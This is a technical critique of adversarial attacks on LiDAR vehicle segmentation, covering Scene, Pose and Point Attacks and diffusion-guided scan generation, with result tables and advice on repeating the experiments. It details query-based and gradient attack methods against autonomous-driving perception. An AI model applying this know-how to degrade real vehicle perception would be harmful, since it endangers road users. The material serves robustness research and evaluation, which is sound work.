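Ding and colleagues state that Scene Attack and Pose Attack, which searches vehicle positions and headings directly, both use Bayesian optimisation. This method builds a statistical model, called a surrogate, that approximates the score with less computation, and uses it to decide which code to try next.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar codes have similar scores. For any untried code, it returns a predicted score $m(z)$ and an uncertainty $s(z)$. The uncertainty is small near codes that the program has already tried and large far from them. One common method then chooses the code with the lowest value of

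$$m(z)-\kappa\, s(z).$$

The number $\kappa$ controls how strongly the search favors unexplored regions. Suppose one candidate is close to the best code so far, with a predicted IoU of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and another is in an unexplored region, with a predicted IoU of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.10. With $\kappa=2$, their values are 0.66 and 0.58, so the program tries the unexplored candidate, which has the lower value. With $\kappa=0.5$, the values are 0.69 and 0.73, so it tries the one near the best code. After the query, the program adds the new score to its data, updates the surrogate, and chooses again.

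This suits a search with few queries because every score affects all later choices. Each choice also takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if the queries themselves take a lot of time or computation. Fitting a standard Gaussian process to $n$ scores takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. That is about a million for 100 scores, which a computer does almost instantly, but about a trillion for 10,000.

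A limit of 100 queries makes more sense for an outsider who has to pay for each query or wants to avoid attention than for a company testing its own model. PolarSeg labels 100 scans in about six seconds. Ray casting and slower models add to this, but the company could still run thousands of queries.

The latent code also has rather many numbers, 32, for a search of 100 queries. Practitioners often treat about twenty variables as the limit for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Two random codes from the T-VAE's bell curve are typically $\sqrt{2\times 32}=8$ units apart, while a typical code is only 5.7 units from the centre. Early in the search, the surrogate therefore has no tested code close enough to most others to predict their scores. Prediction is harder still because a small step in the code can add or remove a car.

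The search can also reach codes far from anything in the T-VAE's training. If each number in a code can run from −3 to 3, the corners of that range are 17 units from the centre. The decoder may produce strange layouts there, and the traffic rules exclude only some kinds of them. Ding and colleagues list no range among their settings. A tester could limit the distance from the centre to about 7, which includes nearly all codes drawn from the bell curve.

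### Bayesian optimisation or BOA

Ding and colleagues cite a 1999 conference paper by Pelikan, Goldberg and colleagues for Bayesian optimisation, but that paper describes a different method with almost the same name, the "Bayesian optimization algorithm" (BOA). BOA is an evolutionary algorithm, related to the genetic algorithm that Tu and colleagues used for their rooftop objects.

BOA starts with a population of candidates, each a string of zeros and ones, and scores them. It fits a Bayesian network, a model of which bits depend on one another, to the better candidates. It then draws new candidates from this network, replaces part of the population with them, and repeats. BOA is designed to learn and preserve combinations of bits that work well together, which a genetic algorithm can break up when it mixes pairs of parents.

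The most likely explanation is a mistake in the reference list, since the text uses the term "Bayesian Optimization (BO)" and the latent code has continuous values. Using the original BOA would require converting the latent code into bits, 128 in total at four bits per number. Scene Attack seems to have no public implementation, so confirming this would require checking which method the original program calls.

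What the limit of 100 iterations means depends on which of the two methods the attack uses. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, an iteration usually means one new code and one query, so 100 iterations use about 100 queries. In BOA, an iteration is a generation. With 50 new candidates per generation, 100 iterations would take 5,000 queries. If BOA had only 100 queries, it could run five generations of 20 candidates, which is very little data for learning how 128 bits depend on one another. A tester who repeats the attack should report both queries and iterations.

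### The box-and-plate test

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of rules on the toy problem, where the goal of the search is to match a picture of coloured boxes on plates. This test is useful because the best possible answer is known, whereas nobody knows how far an ideal attack could lower the IoU.

The rules allowed at most two plates and required the boxes on each plate to have the same colour and be close together. If the decoder generated a third plate, the program penalised that plate for not being empty. To match the colours, it averaged them over the boxes on a plate and pulled every box towards that average, so three boxes with red values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 would all move towards 0.5. This made the boxes match, but finding the right colour depended on the picture error. The program also penalised the squared distance between each box and its plate.

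The search ran for up to 100 steps. The table shows the errors with traffic rules next to the earlier errors for direct search and the T-VAE alone, and includes the reported spread.

| Method | Random start | Good start |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 86.0 ± 9.4 | 7.9 ± 1.2 |
| Direct search with two rules | 90.6 ± 13.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
| T-VAE | 135.1 ± 16.9 | 14.1 ± 2.5 |
| T-VAE with three rules | 14.5 ± 1.3 | 11.8 ± 2.1 |

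From a random start, the rules lowered the T-VAE's error by 89%, to about the level it reached from a good start without them. The drop was very large compared with the spread. From a good start, the rules made little difference, and direct search had the lowest error. Direct search could adjust every box separately and didn't rely on a decoder that might be unable to reproduce the target exactly. But an attacker wouldn't have a good start, because choosing one requires knowing the answer.

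The effect is probably large because, without the rules, a search from a random start gets stuck. If a box is far from its place in the target, a small move barely changes the picture error, so the search has little to guide it. The rules give each box another direction to move in. Ding and colleagues found that the rule penalties fell quickly at first and that the search then took a different path than it did without rules. Three searches from different random starts all found the target scene, along very different paths.

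They attributed this to entanglement, meaning that several numbers in the code control the same property. They think this lets the rules move the search out of a poor region and towards the nearest good solution. The different paths fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they didn't measure entanglement or compare the T-VAE with a less entangled one.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the tree. Direct search did no better with rules than without them, but it received only the plate and colour rules, not the distance rule. The plate rule could add nothing because direct search already had exactly two plates. The result is therefore weak evidence that rules need the T-VAE to be useful. A fair comparison would give direct search all three rules.

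### From matching a picture to attacking a model

The toy rules came from the target picture, so they gave the search correct information about the answer, which had at most two plates, with boxes of one colour close together on each. Traffic rules contain no such information about where a model fails. Requiring cars to point along their lanes makes a layout more plausible, but there is no reason to expect it to lead the search towards harmful layouts.

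Traffic rules can exclude the most harmful layouts. Because they only remove options, they can't help a perfect search find a lower IoU. Suppose the most harmful layout has overlapping cars and an IoU of 0.40, while the most harmful one that obeys the rules has an IoU of 0.55. A perfect search would then reach 0.40 without the rules but only 0.55 with them. A search limited to 100 attempts might still do better with the rules if they keep it out of unproductive regions. The toy problem can't show this trade-off because its best answer obeyed all the rules.

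The toy search also got more information at each step. Its renderer was differentiable, so each step could follow a gradient with a value for each of the 64 numbers in the code, whereas each query in the traffic version returns a single score. Success after 100 gradient steps is therefore weak evidence that 100 black-box queries are enough.

The crowding rule is the most likely to strengthen an attack, because it adds vehicles. More cars then hide one another, and a model may do worse on partly hidden cars. A random layout that obeys this rule might therefore have a low IoU before any search. Ding and colleagues didn't run Scene Attack on traffic without the rules. Pose Attack has neither the rules nor the T-VAE, so comparing it with Scene Attack can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the T-VAE.

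Comparing four runs with the same number of queries would separate the effect of the crowding rule from that of the search. All four should keep the road and direction rules so that the cars stay on the road. The numbers below are invented, and each is the lowest IoU among 100 layouts.

| Choice of codes | Without the crowding rule | With the crowding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.76 |
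| Bayesian optimisation | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In this example, the crowding rule alone lowers the IoU by 0.12, and the search lowers it by another 0.06. A tester who reported only the final IoU of 0.70 might credit the search with a drop that comes mostly from denser traffic. The lowest of 100 scores varies a lot by chance, so the tester should repeat each run with several random seeds.

The tester could also fix the number of vehicles, for example at 15, and let the search change only their positions and headings. If the search finds layouts where the model's IoU is much lower than on random layouts with 15 vehicles, the number of vehicles can't be the reason. Distance and occlusion still could be, so the tester should also compare layouts with similar numbers of visible points on each vehicle.

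## How the attack changes the IoU of the four models

Scene Attack lowered the vehicle IoU of all four models by very different amounts. It left PointNet++ at 0.525, SqueezeSegV3 at 0.650, PolarSeg at 0.851 and Cylinder3D at 0.862. Ding and colleagues published no table of scores on unattacked simulated scans. The closest substitute is each model's average score on scans with small point shifts aimed at the other three models. That average was 0.95 for PointNet++, 0.91 for SqueezeSegV3, 0.93 for PolarSeg and 0.95 for Cylinder3D. Compared with these averages, PointNet++ lost 0.43 and PolarSeg lost 0.08.

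Even the smaller drops in IoU are substantial. One minus the IoU is the share of mislabelled points among all points that belong to a vehicle or are predicted to. For Cylinder3D, this share roughly tripled, from about 4.5% to 13.8%.

The published tables contain no scores for random layouts, so it is harder to tell how much of each loss came from the search and how much came from the extra vehicles that the crowding rule adds.

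### Three attacks and two backgrounds

Ding and colleagues ran three black-box attacks against each model, in the Highway and Intersection backgrounds.

| Attack | What the search changes | Numbers to search | Search method | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Attack | Coordinates of single points | Up to 393,216 | SimBA | No shift above 0.01 |
| Pose Attack | Positions and headings of the vehicles | 3 per vehicle | Bayesian optimisation | None from traffic rules |
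| Scene Attack | Latent code of the T-VAE | 32 | Bayesian optimisation | Three traffic rules |

Ding and colleagues developed Pose Attack because they knew of no existing method that they could compare directly with Scene Attack. According to the 2021 version of the paper, *Semantically Controllable Scene Generation with Guidance of Explicit Knowledge*, Pose Attack keeps the number of vehicles fixed, whereas Scene Attack can add cars during the search. The paper doesn't give the number of vehicles in either attack's scenes, so a difference between their scores may come partly from a difference in traffic density.

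### Why 100 steps of Point Attack do almost nothing

Point Attack chooses its shifts with SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, designed the method to change the label that a network gives to a photograph. The attacker needs to see the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and then repeats these steps:

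1. Pick a random direction $q$ from a fixed set, without using any direction twice. In the simplest set, each direction is one colour value of one pixel.
2. Add a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction and query the network. If the probability of the correct label falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract $\epsilon$ instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the picture as it was. Continue until the network's label changes.

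This works because most directions lower the probability with one sign or the other. On a sample photograph, 73% of the single-pixel directions could do so. An update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average because the first sign tried is often the right one.

The attacker can compute the segmentation loss over all points in a scan and keep the steps that raise it. The attacker still needs the model's probabilities, because moving one point by a centimetre would rarely change a label.

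SimBA also limits the total change. Its directions all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared steps add up:

$$\lVert\delta_T\rVert^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\epsilon^2.$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the total change after $T$ steps, and each $\alpha_t$ is $\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or 0. Suppose Point Attack uses steps of 0.01, equal to its cap, and the coordinates are in metres. After 100 steps, the total change over the whole scan has a length of at most 10 cm. If the attack spread this evenly over 131,072 points, each point would move by about 0.3 mm.

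Point Attack had almost no effect within 100 iterations, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the very large number of dimensions. If each direction is one coordinate of one point, 100 steps change at most 100 of the 393,216 coordinates. In a scan with 2,000 vehicle points, only one or two of those steps would fall on a vehicle.

Even an attack on a single photograph usually takes more queries than this. Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the median attack took 944 queries to change one label, whereas the vehicle IoU depends on thousands of labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) notes that SimBA takes many iterations to converge, while *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it query-efficient. Both descriptions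 are fair, because 944 queries is a lot, but many of SimBA's competitors needed tens of thousands or more.

The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the four models can withstand small shifts. Gkillas and colleagues considerably lowered the scores of three other range-map models with 40 steps of a white-box attack on the range map. An attacker with gradients can adjust every cell at once, whereas SimBA tests one direction at a time.

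Guo and colleagues also tried directions that change a broad, smooth pattern across the picture. Of these directions, 98% could lower the probability of the correct label, and the median number of queries fell to 582. Moving a car in a simulated scene is similar, since it shifts hundreds of points together. But when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, restricting it to broad patterns made it fail on about 2.5% of the images even after 60,000 queries, while changing single pixels succeeded on all of them. A search over 32 numbers has the same weakness in principle, because it can't find a harmful layout that the T-VAE never generates.

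### Pose Attack and impossible traffic

Pose Attack and Scene Attack both lowered the IoU within 100 iterations. The table gives the scores Ding and colleagues reported for the direct attacks, before any models were retrained.

| Model | Pose Attack | Pose-C | Scene Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.390 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 0.467 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| PolarSeg | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.851 |
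| Cylinder3D | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.862 |

The paper doesn't define Pose-C. In the toy problem, "C" marks the version of direct search with added constraints, so Pose-C is probably Pose Attack with some or all of the traffic rules.

Pose Attack lowered the IoU of PointNet++ and SqueezeSegV3 more than Scene Attack did, and that of PolarSeg and Cylinder3D slightly less. Ding and colleagues pointed out that Pose Attack's scenes are unrealistic because vehicles overlap. When two car meshes overlap, each laser ray stops at the nearer surface, so the scan shows one merged shape, perhaps with two roofs at an angle to each other. The simulator still labels all of its points as vehicle. A model that classifies them as something else loses IoU, even though such a shape would not appear on a real road, except perhaps after a crash.

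If Pose-C follows the rules, about 0.25 of Pose Attack's effect on PointNet++ and on SqueezeSegV3 depends on breaking them. For PolarSeg and Cylinder3D, the difference is less than 0.03. This fits the expectation that two cars in one grid cell do little harm, because they share a label. But PointNet++ should have been similarly protected when one of its regions contained two cars, and it still lost the most IoU. The cause may be the merged shapes, or cars placed where cars never stand.

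IoU was 0.04 to 0.13 lower under Scene Attack than under Pose-C on every model. This is the best published evidence that the T-VAE helps a search that obeys the rules, but it is not conclusive because the T-VAE can add cars and Pose Attack can't. A fair test would give both methods the same number of vehicles and apply all three rules to both.

It is also odd that Pose Attack did worse than Scene Attack on two of the models, because a search that can place cars anywhere could reproduce any Scene Attack layout with the same number of vehicles. 100 iterations may not have been enough for Pose Attack, since with eleven or more cars it has to search over more numbers than the 32 in Scene Attack's latent code. Scene Attack's layouts may also have contained more cars than Pose Attack had available.

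### What the violation ratio leaves out

Ding and colleagues measured realism by the ratio of rule violations, the share of objects that break the road rule or the direction rule. The ratio was high for Pose Attack, and they concluded that their own method produces far fewer violations.

The violation ratio leaves out the rule that vehicles should gather but keep a distance, which is the rule that overlaps break. If a scene has 20 cars, all on the road and pointing along their lanes, the ratio is zero even if ten of them overlap with another car. The text nevertheless attributes the high ratio of Pose Attack to overlaps. Overlaps probably do occur together with the violations that the ratio counts, because a search without rules can turn cars across their lanes as easily as it can push them into one another. But the ratio doesn't measure how many cars overlap in either Pose Attack or Scene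 Attack.

The comparison also favours Scene Attack by design. SAG corrects every layout towards the road and direction rules, and the ratio counts violations of the same two rules. A low ratio confirms that the correction works, but it isn't an independent measure of realism. A tester should also measure the share of vehicles that overlap with another and the gaps between cars in each lane, since cars moving at speed keep some distance apart.

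### Highway and intersection

Harmful scenes were generally harder to find with the Highway background than with the Intersection background. Ding and colleagues attributed this to the intersection having many more vehicles. This is plausible, since each additional car gives the layout search more to adjust. But it weakens the case for the search, because the crowding rule adds vehicles on its own.

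Other differences between the two backgrounds could also affect the IoU. The sensor scans cars from the front, the side and every angle between at an intersection, but mostly from the front or rear on a highway. Intersections also tend to have walls, poles and signs close to the traffic, which should make outlines harder to label in a range map. To separate these causes, a tester could place the same number of cars at the same distances in both backgrounds. If the difference in IoU disappeared, the number of vehicles would be the likely cause.

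Ding and colleagues plotted the IoU separately for the two backgrounds, but the tables of direct and transferred scores omit the background and the number of scenes behind each score. An average over both backgrounds would hide a difference between them, and a tester trying to reproduce the score of 0.650 for SqueezeSegV3 wouldn't know which background to use.

### Scenes built against one model and run on another

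For the transfer test, Ding and colleagues built scans to attack one model and ran the other three on them. Each cell of the table gives the IoU under Scene Attack, then the IoU under Point Attack. Where the source and target are the same model, the value is the direct score of Scene Attack from their other table. That score may come from different scenes.

| Built against | PointNet++ | SqueezeSegV3 | PolarSeg | Cylinder3D |
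|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.525 / – | 0.768 / 0.916 | 0.854 / 0.936 | 0.918 / 0.955 |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 0.606 / 0.954 | 0.650 / – | 0.855 / 0.932 | 0.892 / 0.956 |
| PolarSeg | 0.528 / 0.952 | 0.753 / 0.904 | 0.851 / – | 0.908 / 0.953 |
| Cylinder3D | 0.507 / 0.951 | 0.688 / 0.903 | 0.877 / 0.934 | 0.862 / – |

Every transferred layout lowered the target model's IoU. PointNet++ fell to between 0.507 and 0.606, SqueezeSegV3 to between 0.688 and 0.768, PolarSeg to between 0.854 and 0.877, and Cylinder3D to between 0.892 and 0.918. The transferred scans from Point Attack left all four models with IoUs between 0.903 and 0.956. Ding and colleagues concluded that Scene Attack transfers well between models and that Point Attack transfers poorly.

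The comparison is less informative than it looks because the two attacks make changes of very different sizes. Point Attack can move a point by at most 0.01, and it chooses the shifts to suit one network's weights, so they are little more than weak noise to another network. Scene Attack generates a new road full of cars. If those cars are hard to label, they will be hard for many models, not just the one used in the search.

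Point Attack got far more attempts than Scene Attack. Its transfer scores come from 20,000 iterations, which the 2021 version describes as a way to make the comparison fair. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, Point Attack made about 29,000 queries, while Scene Attack made about 100 if each of its iterations used one. Ding and colleagues wrote that Point Attack dramatically reduced the performance of all four models it targeted, but the table cells for those results are empty.

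A large effect would be surprising if SimBA changed one coordinate at a time, because in 20,000 steps it would have tried only about 5% of the coordinates, including about 300 of the 6,000 that belong to 2,000 vehicle points. SimBA can also use directions that move many points at once, and the program may have done so. The description of Point Attack doesn't specify the directions, so anyone repeating it should try both kinds.

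### A shared weakness or simply hard scenes

PointNet++ had an IoU of 0.507 on the layouts built against Cylinder3D, slightly lower than its 0.525 on the layouts built against PointNet++ itself. This suggests that the search did not mostly find weaknesses specific to its target, because PointNet++ would then have scored clearly lowest on the layouts built against it.

The next table extends this comparison to all four models, averaging the transferred scores for each target. The last column gives the drop in IoU from transferred layouts divided by the drop from layouts built against that model. Both drops are measured from the IoU on the transferred Point Attack scans.

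| Target | Point Attack, transferred | Scene Attack, transferred | Scene Attack, direct | Share of the loss that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.952 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 95% |
| SqueezeSegV3 | 0.908 | 0.736 | 0.650 | 66% |
| PolarSeg | 0.934 | 0.862 | 0.851 | 87% |
| Cylinder3D | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.862 | 52% |

Searching for scenes aimed at the model itself reduced IoU only slightly further for PointNet++ and PolarSeg, but by a further 0.09 for SqueezeSegV3 and 0.04 for Cylinder3D. The searches against the latter two models therefore probably found weaknesses specific to them. However, the scores were published without a measure of spread, and a difference of 0.04 could be chance if the number of scenes was small.

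Attacks also didn't transfer better between similar models. PolarSeg and Cylinder3D divide the ground in the same way, but layouts built against Cylinder3D harmed PolarSeg the least of all, and layouts built against PolarSeg harmed Cylinder3D less than those built against SqueezeSegV3, which uses the range map. The uneven transfer that Tu and colleagues found among detectors had suggested that scenes built against either PolarSeg or Cylinder3D might be especially harmful to the other. In every row, PointNet++ scored lowest, followed by SqueezeSegV3, PolarSeg and Cylinder3D, except that Cylinder3D fell just below PolarSeg (0.862 against 0.877) on layouts built against Cylinder3D itself.

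That order matches the models' car IoU on the real SemanticKITTI test scans, where PointNet++ also came last and Cylinder3D first. The match would be expected if the generated scenes are hard in general, since better models usually cope better with hard scenes. It could also come from a weakness that all the models share to different degrees, such as poor labelling of a car when only a corner is visible. An engineer would treat that weakness as a real finding, but a search may not be needed to find it, because a random traffic jam contains plenty of half-hidden cars.

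PointNet++ adds a further reason for doubt, because its benchmark car IoU on real scans is 0.537, close to the middle of the range that Scene Attack produced. The attack may therefore have lowered PointNet++ from an unusually high 0.95 on easy simulated scans only to its usual level on real traffic. The comparison is rough, because Ding and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and scored vehicles against everything else. The same explanation doesn't fit the other three models, which fell below their benchmark scores. SqueezeSegV3 fell to 0.650, compared with a benchmark of 0.925, PolarSeg to 0.851, compared with 0.938, and Cylinder3D to 0.862, compared with 0.971.

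### The missing score for random layouts

The most important missing number is the IoU on random layouts that follow the same rules and have the same number of vehicles at similar distances. Without it, readers cannot calculate how much of the IoU loss the search caused.

Suppose PointNet++'s IoU on random lawful layouts were normally distributed, with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest score among 100 such layouts would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or 0.525. A program that drew 100 layouts at random and kept the worst would then match the published result without learning from its queries. If the average were 0.85 with the same spread, the worst of 100 would score about 0.72, and the search would account for most of the remaining drop to 0.525. Both averages are invented, but the published tables don't rule out either.

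Some of the missing data must have existed during the experiment. Scene Attack starts from a random code, so every run first scores a layout that the search has not yet changed. However, the published procedure scores this layout before applying the traffic rules. A tester who wants the right comparison should draw random codes, apply the traffic rules to their layouts, including the crowding rule, and then make the scans.

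Even with random layouts for comparison, the search may simply have chosen more distant or more hidden cars. A tester can estimate this part by sorting the cars into groups by distance and by how much of each car is visible. For each group $b$, let $r_b$ be the share of points that the model labels correctly on random layouts, and let $n_b$ be the number of vehicle points in the attacked scene. The expected score is

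$$\text{IoU}_{\text{expected}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b r_b}{\sum_b n_b+FP},$$

where $FP$ is the usual number of false positives on a random layout.

Suppose the model's average IoU on random layouts is 0.93, and an attacked scene with 2,000 vehicle points has an IoU of 0.65. The scene's points belong to the following groups.

| Cars in the attacked scene | Vehicle points | Correct share on random layouts | Expected correct points |
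|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 1,000 | 97% | 970 |
| Half hidden | 600 | 85% | 510 |
| Mostly hidden | 400 | 60% | 240 |

With 100 false positives, the expected IoU is 1,720 / 2,100 = 0.82. So 0.11 of the loss comes from a harder mix of cars, and the other 0.17 remains to be explained by their arrangement. The 0.17 is more interesting for understanding the model, but the harder mix is also useful to someone who only wants a difficult test set, provided that the test report describes it.

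Groups that are too broad would exaggerate the effect of the arrangement. If "mostly hidden" covers cars from 5% to 40% visible, the search could select cars near 5%, and the effect of their low visibility could be mistaken for an effect of the arrangement. The tester should narrow the groups until the expected score stops changing much, as far as the number of cars allows.

### Repeating the experiment

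The scores given here come from the 2021 to 2023 preprints, not the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* as *Semantically Adversarial Scene Generation with Explicit Knowledge Guidance* (2025), and they concern models from 2020 or earlier. The transfer values are the same in the June 2021 and July 2023 versions, so the revisions didn't add a second run of that test. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) also attacks LiDAR segmentation, but it generates the range map itself instead of arranging vehicles, so it isn't a repeat of Scene Attack.

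A repeat with current models would need more comparisons than the original.

| Addition | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Unattacked simulated scans for each model and background | The level from which to measure every loss |
| Random lawful layouts, with the same number of vehicles and of queries | How much the search adds to chance |
| Random layouts as an extra row in the transfer table | Whether harm to other models requires a search at all |
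| Scores by distance and visible share of each car | Whether the attack found harder cars or a harmful arrangement |
| The same vehicles in both backgrounds | Whether the surroundings matter apart from vehicle numbers |
| Pose Attack with all three rules and a matching number of vehicles | Whether the T-VAE helps |
| Random point shifts as large as those of Point Attack | Whether Point Attack does more than add noise |
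| The share of overlapping vehicles | Whether the layouts are physically possible |
| Several dozen starts, with the spread of the scores | Which small differences are more than chance |

The tester should also check the simulated cars, since missing intensity or lost returns could make hidden cars harder to label than they would be on a road.

The tester should try random layouts first. Running 100 of them on the four models takes only 400 queries per background, and the same scans serve as the comparison for both the direct attacks and the transfer test. If the lowest IoU from the random layouts were as low as Scene Attack's, the tester could skip the Bayesian optimisation and use the remaining time to find out which cars the models had missed.

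## Generating the scan itself with a diffusion model

Scene Attack builds its scan from car meshes, a CARLA background and ray casting, each of which can make the scan differ from a real one. A generative model trained on real scans can produce the whole range map directly, and an attacker can steer it towards scans that a segmentation model labels badly. Bouras, Makris and colleagues did this in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, posted in July 2026. At a medium setting, their attack reduced the target network's car IoU from 42.1% to 5.8%. But the network did poorly on these generated scans even before the attack, and some labels counted as errors may be correct for a car that the attack has deformed.

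### How diffusion produces a scan

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean example $z_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the example remains at the highest step. A network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. Suppose a clean value is 2, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The mixture $z_t$ is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program recovers the clean value as (2.2 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 2. If the network predicts 0.5 instead, the program gets 2.375.

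To generate a new example, the program starts from pure noise. It estimates the clean values, mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeats, because a single prediction from pure noise would be very rough. Bouras and colleagues used 50 steps of a method called DDIM, which adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always leads to the same scan.

*Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (Ran, Guizilini and Wang, 2024) introduces LiDM, the generator used in the attack. LiDM compresses a range map into a smaller latent code, runs the diffusion on the code, and decodes the result. The points from one laser beam form a curve in space and occupy one row of the map, so LiDM starts by compressing the map only along its rows. Training also compares the 3D positions of the decoded points with those of the originals, because a small error in the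 map can show up as a dent in a car.

The version used for the attack also takes a label map, which gives a class for every cell of the range map, and generates surfaces to fit it. Bouras and colleagues took their label maps from sequence 08 of SemanticKITTI, so the cars stand where they stood in a recorded street. The attack searches for harmful surfaces within that arrangement, unlike Scene Attack, which searches for a harmful arrangement of traffic.

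### Pushing the latent code towards errors

The attack leaves the first half of the denoising steps alone. After each later step, it decodes the latent code into a range map, runs a segmentation network on it, and compares the predictions with the label map. The loss is the average cross-entropy over the labelled cells $\Omega$:

$$L(z)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\text{CE}\big(g(z)_{ij},\,y_{ij}\big).$$

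Here $g(z)$ stands for the network's predictions on the decoded scan, and $y$ is the label map. The program computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the latent code and moves the code a fixed distance $s$ along it:

$$z\leftarrow z+s\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert}.$$

The next denoising step starts from the shifted code. Denoising tends to pull the code back towards ordinary scans, while the pushes move it towards scans that the network gets wrong. LiDM's decoder rounds each part of the code to an entry in a fixed list, which would block the gradient, so the attack skips the rounding when it computes the push.

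Starting halfway lets the overall layout of the scene form first. It also avoids the noisiest codes, where the segmentation network's gradient would be of little use because the network has never trained on noisy scans. This problem persists to some degree at the halfway point, because the attack decodes the partly noisy code instead of the estimate of the clean one. Bouras and colleagues suggest training a segmentation network on noisy range maps to get better gradients.

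The last push comes after the final denoising step, so no denoising follows to correct it. A tester could leave out that push and measure how much of the effect remains.

Because DDIM is deterministic, the program can also generate a clean version of every attacked scan from the same starting noise and label map. Any difference between the two scans comes from the pushes. Scene Attack's published results don't include such a baseline.

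### The effect on two networks

Bouras and colleagues generated 1,024 scans for each setting, using gradients from CENet, one of the range-map networks in LiDAR-SHIELD. To measure transfer, they also tested the scans on RangeNet++, which had no influence on how the scans were generated. At strength $s=6$, the mIoU fell by 46.8% on CENet and by 40.1% on RangeNet++.

These percentages are relative to the clean generated scans, on which CENet had an mIoU of only 9.2 and RangeNet++ 18.9. CENet therefore lost 4.3 points, while RangeNet++, which was not used to create the attack, lost 7.6. When Gkillas and colleagues attacked CENet on real scans with an $\ell_2$ limit of 6, it lost 17.4 points, or 28% of its original score.

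The baseline mIoU of 9.2 also depends on very few classes. The IoUs of all 19 classes on CENet add up to about 175 points. Road contributes 66, cars 42, sidewalk 37 and building 13, while traffic signs contribute less than 2. Cars account for about 44% of the total IoU loss at strength 6. The car IoU is therefore more informative than the mIoU here, and closer to the vehicle IoU of Scene Attack.

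Two settings control the attack: the strength of each push and when the pushes begin. The next table lists the five published combinations in order of total distance pushed, which is the strength times the number of guided steps.

| Strength | Guided steps out of 50 | Total distance pushed | Fall in mIoU, CENet (%) | Fall in mIoU, RangeNet++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
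| 10 | 12 | 120 | 50.5 | 36.0 |
| 6 | 25 | 150 | 46.8 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 37 | 222 | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 64.2 | 58.4 |

The harm to RangeNet++ rises steadily with the total distance. CENet is an exception, since 12 strong pushes near the end harmed it more than 25 weaker ones. Late pushes may exploit details specific to the network that supplies the gradient, while earlier ones may change the scan in ways that also affect other networks. Five runs are too few to establish this, but an attacker who doesn't know the target model has some reason to start early.

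The attack can also target a specific error. In a published example, the goal was to make CENet label road as sidewalk. Of the cells CENet had labelled road in the clean twin, 35.8% changed to sidewalk, 13.1% changed to another label, and 51.1% stayed road.

### FGSM and SegPGD as comparisons

Bouras and colleagues compared their attack with two that make small changes to a finished scan. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, in which every cell of the range map $x$ moves by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

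$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

SegPGD is a version of PGD designed for segmentation. In its early steps, it gives most weight to the points that the network still labels correctly, because the others are already wrong. Bouras and colleagues ran it for 20 steps. Both attacks started from clean generated scans and used CENet's gradients.

| Attack | Fall in mIoU, CENet (%) | Fall in mIoU, RangeNet++ (%) | Car IoU, CENet (%) | Car IoU, RangeNet++ (%) | FRID |
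|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.1 | 68.5 | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=3$ | 25.7 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 51.3 | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=6$ | 46.8 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 31.3 | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, $s=10$ | 64.2 | 58.4 | 1.2 | 16.6 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.016$ | 54.3 | 45.9 | 4.7 | 53.2 | 109.8 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.063$ | 61.3 | 65.7 | 2.3 | 26.8 | 135.5 |
| FGSM, $\epsilon=0.120$ | 63.2 | 77.5 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 207.5 |
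| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.004$ | 53.3 | 21.7 | 3.8 | 67.4 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.016$ | 91.6 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 | 107.8 |
| SegPGD, $\epsilon=0.120$ | 98.0 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 | 133.4 |

FRID, in the last column, measures how much the scans as a group differ from real ones, and lower is better. Bouras and colleagues stress the comparison between guided diffusion at strength 6 and SegPGD with the smallest limit. The two have similar FRIDs and similar effects on CENet, but guided diffusion harms RangeNet++ almost twice as much.

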